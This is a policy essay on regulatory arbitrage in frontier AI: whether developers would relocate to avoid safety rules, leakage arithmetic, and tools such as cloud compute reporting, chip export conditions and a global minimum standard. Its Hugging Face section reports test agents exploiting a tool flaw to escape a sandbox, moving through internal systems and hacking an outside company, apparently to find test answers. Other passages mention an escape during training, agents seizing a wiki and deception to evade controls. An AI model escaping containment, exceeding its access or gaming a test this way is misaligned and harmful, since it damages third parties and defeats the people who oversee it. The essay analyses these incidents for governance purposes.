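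Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers comes largely from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let start-ups test products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better companies to begin with. He also reports that the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992 and charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. This example shows that adequate staffing speeds up reviews, and implies that understaffing can make them very slow. A survey that he presents as early data on AI regulation in fact concerns investors in digital assets.

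Abiri's conclusion holds up better than these examples do when applied to the frontier laws now in force. The Future Society's estimate of 0.07% of development costs makes it hard to argue that disclosure and evaluation duties could cause anyone to lose a race. The industry's argument is much stronger against rules that could stop a training run or delay a release for months. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do serious damage, and cites American banking rules that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

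China's behaviour also fits both sides' accounts. In 2023 its regulators dropped blanket licensing from their draft rules on generative AI, which looks like loosening rules to compete. But they kept security assessments and content controls, and Baidu had to wait about six months for approval to release ERNIE Bot. American legislators would therefore be wrong to assume that Chinese developers face no rules, although those rules are aimed more at political content than at catastrophic risk.

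### Four possible outcomes for the world

The game in which governments and companies respond to each other within one country has an international version. In it, Lancieri and colleagues describe four outcomes:

- Many countries keep their own rules and tolerate some arbitrage. This works if compliance is cheap and companies don't lose much by adapting their products.
- Governments harmonise their rules through treaties or mutual recognition. Competition authorities have moved some way towards this on mergers, because a single country can block an international deal.
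- One large market sets the standard for everyone, as when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
- Countries insist on separate regimes whatever the cost, and companies must build different products or abandon markets.

A government that tries to prevent arbitrage by extending its laws abroad can make fragmentation worse, because companies then face more conflicting rules. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect some pressure for harmonisation among groups of countries with similar interests. In 2025 they forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where the benefits are clear. They thought neither worldwide harmonisation nor a Brussels effect was likely soon.

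Events since then partly fit the forecast. China and the United States have kept separate regimes, and the US government briefly cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Europe kept its regulatory obligations for frontier models, while most other governments imposed none. Within the United States, three large states have moved towards harmonising their rules without waiting for Congress.

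Lancieri and colleagues also suggested that President Trump's January 2025 order might invite companies to move to the United States for its lighter rules, though the leading developers were already there. They worried more that countries would harmonise around the weak rules that companies wanted. The original FRONTIER Act could have had a similar effect among American states by blocking new state duties, without any company having to move or threaten to move.

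## What relocation would do to the control of catastrophic risk

If a developer moves to Abu Dhabi and stops selling in France, people in France stop using its products and are no longer affected by their ordinary faults. But a catastrophe that the developer causes could still harm them. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that attacks computer networks without anyone telling it to, can harm people who have never used it. A country can therefore lose control over a catastrophic risk and remain exposed to it.

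Catastrophic harm can also begin while a developer is still training or testing a model, so a rule that applies at the point of sale may come too late. Fines can't repair the damage either. The maximum EU fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover is 0.6% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test at OpenAI harmed an outside company before any release. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. The model mainly responsible was used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

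The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a testing environment cut off from the internet. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that they found an unknown flaw in the one tool with outside access, moved through OpenAI's research systems and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the test answers.

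IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

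The damage was small compared with a catastrophe, but no market-access rule would have prevented it, because the model was not on sale. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, called a test that harms third parties "a classic externality". Anthropic and Google have since reported similar incidents.

### If the test had run abroad

Running the same test on servers in Abu Dhabi would have made no difference to OpenAI's position under the EU AI Act, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered the test at all. The Act exempts work before release, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that the Act covers the July attack,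 but a Commission official argued that it could if an escape affected the EU market.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable may plausibly depend on which models are involved. According to Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the July test included both a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal prototype. If only unreleased models had escaped, the incident would be harder to connect to a model on the European market.

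An incident must also be serious enough for the Act to require a report. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about a separate episode in which its agents took over a German wiki, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it, because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than the Act, since developers who follow it are expected to take near misses into account in their risk management. A developer that gave up its European customers would have little reason to keep following the code.

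California's SB 53 covers OpenAI but may not have required it to report the July attack. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

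California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If OpenAI's servers were in Abu Dhabi and the same managers were in San Francisco, California could bring nearly the same case, because it concerns decisions that people made at headquarters.

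American computer fraud law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face, so a negligence claim would be more promising. Hugging Face could bring one wherever the test ran, because it suffered the harm in the United States.

The table shows how three versions of the move would affect these laws. In the last version, the developer has no customers or assets in Europe or the United States.

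| Law | Servers in Abu Dhabi, staff in San Francisco | Servers and staff in Abu Dhabi, same customers | Everything in Abu Dhabi, no Western customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed, as before | Disputed, as before | Very probably does not apply |
| California SB 53 | Applies | Probably applies because of Californian sales | Text covers it, with little prospect of enforcement |
| California nuisance and unfair-competition law | Nearly the same case | Weaker case | Possible only if the harm reached California |
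| Negligence claim by the victim | Possible | Possible | Possible, but damages would be hard to collect |
| Emirati law on frontier models | None at the end of 2025 | None at the end of 2025 | None at the end of 2025 |

So moving the servers alone would have changed very little. After the last version of the move, the developer could still harm Western companies. Their main remedy would be to sue the developer afterward, and it would have no assets for a court to seize.

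### What a regulator would no longer see

A regulator that loses a developer also loses much of its information about the developer's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before announcing their incidents, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic found its three cases by checking more than 140,000 past test runs. A company with no European customers would have much less reason to run such a search or to tell the Commission what it found.

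Regulators don't see everything even when a developer stays in their jurisdiction. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told state investigators there had been more than 80. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material. OpenAI commissioned an investigation by two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR thinks a proper inquiry would also have to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

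California can ask a judge to make OpenAI produce its records, and if the company refuses, the court can reach its offices, bank accounts and managers in the state. A foreign developer could ignore the subpoena. The European Commission's powers over model providers extend further because they depend on sales in Europe. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission has sent questions to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Neither power is much use against a developer that doesn't need the European market.

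Whistleblowers can partly replace inspections. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox that the EU's AI Office runs for people who work with model providers. An engineer in Abu Dhabi could also write to it, but at greater risk. Foreign workers' residence permits there usually depend on their employer, so a foreign engineer whom the company identified could lose both the job and the right to stay.

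A dangerous training run may have to be stopped within hours. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox during training, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No regulator could have obtained a court order in that time. An order would be more useful against a company that wants to continue a dangerous project for weeks, but if the company's managers and servers were both in Abu Dhabi, only the Emirati government could enforce it.

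The regulator would also know less about the companies that stayed, because developers use similar methods and often run into the same problems. The July attack led California and Brussels to question OpenAI about its testing, and the answers could help them write better rules for all developers. If the developer with the most advanced models left, regulators would learn about new dangers later.

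### How much leakage a rule can survive

A rule can still reduce total risk when some developers leave. Suppose that without it, a country's frontier developers create a total risk of 100, in arbitrary units. The rule cuts the risk from the activity it covers to 60. Activity that leaves becomes 20% riskier than it was before the rule, because the new host supervises it less. If *L* is the share that leaves, total risk is

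60(1 − *L*) + 120*L* = 60 + 60*L*.

If a quarter of development relocates, total risk is 75, so the rule still achieves most of the reduction it would have achieved with no relocation. The rule raises total risk only if more than two thirds of development relocates, because the total then exceeds 100, its level without the rule.

If a rule cuts the risk it covers by a fraction *c*, and departure raises risk by a fraction *g*, the break-even share is *c*/(*c* + *g*), and the rule fails when *L* is above it. In the example, *c* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.2. With the same *g*, a rule that cut risk by only 5% would fail once more than a fifth of the activity left. If departure doubled the risk, a rule that cut risk by 40% would fail once more than about 29% left.

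A stricter rule can reduce total risk no more than a milder one if it drives away more activity. If the stricter rule cut covered risk to 30 but half of the activity relocated, the total would again be 75.

*L* has to measure the share of risk that relocates, which a count of companies or chips may understate. The most careless developers would have to change the most under a safety rule, so they may be the first to leave. If the quarter of activity that left had originally carried half of the risk, total risk would be 90 instead of 75, and the rule would reduce risk by only a quarter as much as it would have with no leakage.

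### When one careless developer is enough

Adding up the risks works well for accidents that happen independently. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one is then 9.6%. The rule cuts each developer's chance to 0.6%, which brings the total down to 5.8%. If one developer relocates and its chance rises to 1.2%, the total is 6.4%. Although a single accident would be a disaster for everyone, one departure cancels only a small part of the gain because the other nine developers are still safer.

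Some risks depend almost entirely on the least careful developer. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of an island where each resident builds part of a sea wall. The lowest part determines whether the island floods, so raising the others does nothing. If AI risk works like this, total risk equals that of the least careful developer whose models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. With ten developers of equal size, the two models give very different results:

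| Developers that leave | Total if risks add up | Total if the least careful determines it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 66 | 120 |
| 3 | 78 | 120 |
| 7 | 102 | 120 |

In the last column, one departure is enough to make the rule worse than no rule at all.

Misuse is closer to the sea wall model, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one provider that will give it and can try them all. Strict safeguards at nine companies would mostly lead that person to a tenth with weaker ones. Accidental escapes like the one in July are closer to the additive model, because each developer's tests add a separate risk. The escapes may not be fully independent, though, since a training method that several developers use could cause the same failure in all their models.

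A legislature worried mainly about accidents can accept a stricter rule even if it causes some developers to leave. This would be a bad trade-off if its main worry were misuse, because it would then need to reach every capable provider.

### Weaker developers, offshore services and released weights

AI capability can end up outside a country's rules in three ways. A leading developer can move its people and models to a permissive country, which would put frontier capability there at once. A weaker developer can grow in a permissive country, perhaps by hiring people and winning customers that strict rules had pushed away. Or a developer in such a country can publish a model's weights, so that anyone anywhere can run it.

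The American government could probably stop a leading developer from leaving, but it has much less control over companies and files that were never in the United States. Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023), a Lawfare essay, compares these dangers to offshore finance, where a wealthy person can spread ownership of a yacht over shell companies in several countries so that no government sees the whole arrangement. He imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model without safeguards from a firm in Ireland, runs it in a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey.

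In this example, no frontier developer has to relocate. The service only needs a model good enough for the job, a rented server and customers who don't mind where it is based. A market-access rule covers the service if it sells in a regulated country, but the authorities may be unable to find its owner. Harming the election's voters doesn't bring the service under the rule, because they aren't its customers.

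Nussbaum argues that avoiding rules should be easier with AI than with ships, which owners can place under less strict laws even though ships are large and easy to track. The argument is convincing for copied weights and small services, but less so for training a frontier model, which takes hundreds of megawatts of power and chips that the United States can withhold. Nussbaum noted in 2023 that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and he expected problems to come later, as models became smaller and cheaper to run.

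How soon it comes depends on how far openly released models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, although the two estimates used different methods. Benchmarks may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at long, unfamiliar tasks.

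With a three-month lag, an ability that the leading developers release with safeguards in January could be available without them in April. Rules for the leading developers would then mostly delay unsafeguarded access. Software companies could use the three months to find and fix many of the flaws that a new model can exploit. The same delay would help little against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

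Publishing weights is also harder to reverse than relocation. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi could come back or accept new rules, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights and modest computing power can train the safeguards out of them. The AI Act gives openly released models no general exemption if they pose systemic risk, so a European developer has to assess the dangers before releasing one. But if a developer with no business in Europe ignores that duty, fining it won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

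The leakage formula does not capture this third route. When a foreign developer publishes its weights, no activity leaves the country with the strict rule, so *L* is zero, but the risk rises everywhere, including in that country.

### Whether leakage is a reason for weaker rules

The evidence so far suggests that leakage among leading developers is very low. None has moved its headquarters or research abroad to avoid a safety law. The threat of departures doesn't seem to have intimidated California's attorney general either. The state sued OpenAI even though, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

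Climate policy offers a rough comparison. In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 studies, mostly based on economic models. They found that for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide that a group of countries cut, emissions elsewhere rose by an average of about 14 tonnes if imports faced no carbon charge. In the leakage model above, the same ratio would mean that about 5% of the activity left, giving a total risk of 63. This gives only a sense of scale, because steelworks and AI laboratories move for different reasons. Climate leakage also happens when foreign competitors expand, so a rule can increase activity abroad even if no company moves.

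Opponents of strict rules worry more about those competitors. If a rule slows the careful developers, a less careful one may build the most powerful model first. The strength of this argument depends on how much the rule raises the less careful developer's chance of doing so. Suppose a careful leader's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's has a 12% chance, and the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 10.4%. A rule that cuts the leader's risk to 6% would raise the overall risk only if it pushed the rival's chance of finishing first above 73%. Rules on documentation and incident reports are very unlikely to raise it that much.

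The answer changes if the rival is far more dangerous. If the rival's model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 18% without the rule, and the rule increases that risk if it raises the rival's chance of winning above 27%. A rule that stopped the leader's training for several months could plausibly do that when the rival is close behind. Someone who believes foreign developers are this reckless can therefore oppose long compulsory pauses and still support reporting duties.

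The argument also assumes that the leaders are more careful, which the events of 2026 make harder to take for granted. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other companies' systems during tests. The public knows about most of these failures because the companies or their victims disclosed them. A developer in a country with no reporting duty might have had as many, or far more, without outsiders finding out.

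## Measures that make relocation pointless or harder

A government worried about relocation can make moving pointless by applying its rules wherever a developer goes, or it can make moving harder. Its five main instruments are conditions on sales, obligations on cloud companies, conditions on chip exports, limits on departure, and a minimum standard agreed with other governments.

### Conditions on sales that cover development

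The AI Act's duties on model providers do not cover models that are never offered in Europe. A legislature could close this gap by letting a company sell a model only if it proves that it trained the model safely and that it tests its unreleased models too, wherever it does the work. Ordinary legislation would be enough, and the country where the developer is based would not have to consent. A developer that moved its training, staff or headquarters would still have to meet these conditions to sell in that legislature's market.

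Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules have to cover development as well as release, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and models can spread quickly once they exist. *Certified Safe* describes how a developer could prove that it was training a model safely. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator how it expected the model's capabilities to grow and how it would protect the weights. During training, it would test the unfinished model against those predictions. If the model already matched the best existing one a third of the way through, with much more improvement to come, the regulator could order a pause. The developer and regulator would also agree on requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. The proposal is for an American regulator, but a government could demand the same evidence from a company that trained in Abu Dhabi.

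The United States already does something similar with medicines. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also inspects foreign factories that supply the American market. It can't force a factory in India to admit its inspectors, but since 2012 American law has treated a medicine as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can then stop the product at the border.

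These inspections don't always work. In 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with ingredients from China, was linked to dozens of American deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. For years the FDA also gave many foreign factories weeks of notice before an inspection, while it usually inspected American ones unannounced.

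An AI inspector would have a harder job than a factory inspector. A factory has a production line and samples to test, but the main evidence of a training run is records that the developer controls. If the developer hid an unreleased model, no imported product would reveal it. The inspector would need an independent record of how much compute the developer had used, which its cloud supplier might be able to provide.

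International trade law probably doesn't rule out such conditions. The United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body objected that the United States treated exporting countries unequally, but it accepted a revised version of the ban in 2001. The shrimp case is only a rough guide, because a separate agreement covers services, which probably include online access to a model.

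A condition on sales does not bind a developer with no customers in the market. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a British bill must have international scope because developers are spread around the world, but Britain may be too small a market to impose an expensive condition alone.

### Duties on cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate developers partly through compute providers, the companies that run large data centres. A provider would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of who used its chips, check those records against what developers told the government, and cut off customers that broke the rules.

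The provider would first identify the customer and its owners. It would then work out whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, using information such as power consumption and traffic between chips. It could estimate the total compute from the number of chips and the hours of use, which it already records for billing. If the total passed a legal threshold, it would report the training run. None of this requires reading the customer's code or data.

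President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at a third of its capacity, such a cluster would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 days. The order also told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Heim and colleagues think Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could make cloud companies police American customers as well.

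This measure covers unreleased models, because a training run uses the same compute whether or not the developer releases the model. It also reduces the benefit of moving training abroad on rented chips. If OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi in a data centre run by an American cloud company, the US government could still demand records from that company.

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by doing part of a run with one provider and continuing it with another. Providers would therefore have to report unusually fast use of compute as well as large totals, and share some information with each other. Providers currently need access to a customer's code and data to tell whether it ran a particular safety test. Some chips have protected areas that might let a customer prove it ran the test without revealing anything else, but nobody has fully validated the technique in commercial use.

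The provider may also have little incentive to catch its customer breaking the rules. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommend outside checks on providers and protection for whistleblowers in such cases.

Heim and colleagues concede that one country acting alone could push customers and providers, including those behind the riskiest projects, towards places with less oversight. Some governments might advertise light oversight to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate tax. Allies may also object because American cloud companies would be reporting on European customers to the US government. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. As a compromise, Heim and colleagues suggest that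 a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information.

One proposal is to create an international body that sets standards for cloud companies. It would be modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and puts pressure on countries that don't meet them. Countries that refused to apply the cloud standards could lose access to advanced chips.

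### Safety conditions on chip exports

The American government already attaches conditions to chips, and in November 2026 it extended them to cloud services. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier.

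Suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre also needs a licence if it uses the chips to train or supply models for these companies.

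The rule includes much of the customer-identification scheme that Heim and colleagues proposed, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions on American technology. The rule does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so an American developer could train one in Malaysia without any safety evaluation and still comply.

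The rule makes some moves easier for American developers than for others. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule of January 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removes both the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the control on model weights, so restoring either would take a new rule.

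The conditions on the Gulf licences, as far as the government has described them, also concern security and reporting. Anthropic's promise of pre-release access in June 2026 came closer to a safety condition, but it was unrelated to chip exports.

The government could write a safety condition into export licences for large data centres. The condition could require the operator to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, admit inspectors and refuse developers that had not passed an independent evaluation. Export-control law serves national security and foreign policy, so a condition about biological weapons would fit more easily than one about biased hiring software. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a worse position in the export-control system. The government could put similar pressure on countries that host relocated developers.

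Courts might not accept a safety condition on how a foreign data centre uses its chips, because it would raise the same doubts about BIS's authority as restrictions on remote access. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

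It would also work only while foreign data centres needed American technology and the US government was willing to accept lost sales. That willingness varies. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

### Limits on departure

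The president probably already has enough power under export-control and emergency law to stop a frontier developer from leaving. Congress could pass a narrower law requiring a licence to move the weights of the most capable models abroad. It could also require advance notice, as California's agreement with OpenAI does for a headquarters move.

Governments can also charge companies for leaving rather than forbid it. Israel gives companies research grants and requires official approval before they transfer know-how developed with the money abroad. The company then normally has to repay more than it received, up to about six times the grant. A government that subsidised a developer's data centres could attach similar terms, and the developer would know the cost of leaving before it accepted the subsidy.

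Blocking a company's foreign sale or move is worse for investors because they can't easily predict it. If they see a 5% chance that the government will block a sale or move that would raise the company's value by a fifth, they should pay about 1% less for its shares. An established developer can bear this, but founders who haven't yet incorporated can avoid the risk by starting in another country. A strict exit rule could therefore keep existing developers at home while driving new ones abroad.

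A ban on moving to a friendly country would also harm allies and give them another reason to build their own suppliers. Within weeks of the June order, Austria proposed to host Anthropic. To limit the damage to the rule of law, Congress could publish the criteria for refusing a licence, set a deadline for the decision and let the company appeal to a court. Anthropic had none of these protections under the June letter.

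Even a fair exit rule only keeps a developer under its home country's laws and does not itself make the developer safer, so the rule is more useful if that country already regulates development. It would also do less harm to allies if it allowed moves to countries with equivalent rules.

### A common minimum

Governments could agree on equivalent rules in advance without a treaty on every aspect of AI. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) assess nine policy areas by asking whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can exploit differences between laws, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether incompatible rules cause problems.

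They find strong benefits from international rules on oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, bias and the distribution of chips. Incident monitoring meets the test because an accident in Abu Dhabi can harm people in France, a developer might move to avoid reporting requirements, and few governments have the engineers to investigate accidents. A common format would also let regulators compare reports. Biased hiring software mostly harms people where employers use it, so a market-access rule can deal with it locally.

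A minimum set of rules for frontier developers could therefore be short. It might require them to evaluate models before and during use, report incidents (including those involving unreleased models), and give inspectors access. It might also require cloud companies to report large training runs.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting chips to them. A country that wanted to attract developers with lax rules would then lose markets and hardware.

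A minimum standard would need few governments at first, because compute is concentrated in a few countries. In the incomplete 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 88% of the computing performance outside China, so a standard would cover very little without US participation. If China didn't join, the standard would still leave out a serious competitor.

No international agreement in force in December 2026 appears to set a binding minimum for frontier developers. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks, but there is no penalty for failing to do so. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers have criticized many initiatives for relying on voluntary commitments or vague principles, and it recommends a treaty instead. Among the 2026 proposals, Trahan's outline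 for the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a binding minimum, but it would apply only among American states.

### The global minimum tax as a precedent

Corporate tax shows how a minimum can work even if a low-tax country refuses to join. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. No country has to raise its tax rate, but if a group pays less than 15% in one country, another country can collect the difference.

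Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country where it pays €5 million in tax, a rate of 5%. It owes a top-up of 10 percentage points, but only on the profit left after an exclusion. Once a transition period ends, the exclusion equals 5% of the subsidiary's payroll plus 5% of its tangible assets. With a payroll of €40 million and tangible assets of €160 million, the exclusion is €10 million, so the top-up is 10% of the remaining €90 million, or €9 million.

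The low-tax country can collect the €9 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country therefore gains little by keeping its tax low and has a good reason to raise it and keep the money.

An AI agreement could copy this order. The country hosting a training run would supervise it first. If its supervision fell short of the minimum, the developer's home country would carry out the missing checks, and if that country failed too, the countries where the developer sold its models would do so. The UAE could keep foreign inspectors out by meeting the minimum itself.

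A government can't make up for a missing safety test after a catastrophe the way it can collect missing tax after the year ends. The other countries would need notice before training began and a right to inspect, or they would learn about the gap too late. A model with no customers could also escape the last step.

The tax's exceptions would cause more trouble in an AI safety agreement. The tax excludes some profit from real investment, so a $30 billion data centre would shelter $1.5 billion of profit a year. That is defensible for a tax aimed mainly at paper profits, but an equivalent exception in a safety agreement would exempt the sites that mattered most. Small operations, governments and non-profits can also escape the tax, and a safety agreement with the same exemptions could leave out a state laboratory training a frontier model.

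The United States obtained a much larger exception. After it threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt groups with American parents from top-ups collected by the parent's country or by third countries. Host countries can still impose their own minimum tax on these groups. If an AI agreement made a similar exception for American developers, most of the world's frontier companies would be exempt from the rules meant to cover them when their host country does nothing.

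### The five instruments compared

| Instrument | Coverage of unreleased models | Governments needed | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development conditions on sales | Yes, if the law covers the whole company and it wants to sell there | One with a large market | Europe requires documentation of how a provider trained the model it sells, but no advance approval of training |
| Duties on cloud companies | Yes, above a compute threshold | One to start; most host countries to limit leakage | American rules require customer checks aimed at China; no American duty to report all large training runs |
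| Safety conditions on chip exports | Yes, if the conditions cover training | The United States, with support from other countries in the supply chain | Diversion and security conditions exist; no general safety conditions |
| Limits on departure | Yes, but without any duty to make them safe | The home country | American powers exist, but nobody has used them to stop a frontier developer from relocating |
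| Common minimum | Yes, if members include internal deployment | The United States and a few other hosts; China for nearly full coverage | Proposals and voluntary promises only |

Duties on cloud providers look like the most useful next step against hidden training. They cover unreleased models, a single government can introduce them, and the November rule has already made many data centres check their customers. They can't establish whether a model is safe, so a government would still need to set conditions on development.

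### The case for keeping some variety

If every government adopts the same wrong rule, they all make the same mistake, as has happened in banking. Roberta Romano, who studied reincorporation in 1985, has also criticised the international Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold. Those rules treated mortgage assets as relatively safe, which encouraged banks in many countries to hold the same kinds of investment, and many of those banks ran into trouble together in 2008.

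A shared compute threshold could leave dangerous models unregulated. If every country regulated only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers learned to build dangerous models with less, no regulator would have a duty to examine them. Europe's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP currently provides some protection against this. US states have also tried different requirements, such as California's summaries of internal risks and Illinois's annual audits, and other governments can copy whichever work.

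Variety is especially valuable in testing. Suppose one test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time. If every country relies on that test, they all miss the capability 20% of the time. If two countries use different, equally good tests that fail independently, the chance that both miss it falls to 4%. Real tests would share some weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, one regulator's discovery could protect people everywhere if that regulator shared the result.

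Coordination has other drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists long negotiations and a loss of national sovereignty and regulatory experimentation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle, and that it is hard to attract many members while keeping the rules strict. For example, an agreement signed in 2023 might not have covered agents that escape during testing, and changing it could have taken years.

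These are good arguments against identical rules but weaker ones against a shared minimum, because differences between countries' rules do the most damage when one country has no safeguards at all. Governments could agree that developers must report incidents and admit inspectors. Each government could still choose its own tests and add stricter rules. Governments could also agree on a date to revise the compute threshold.
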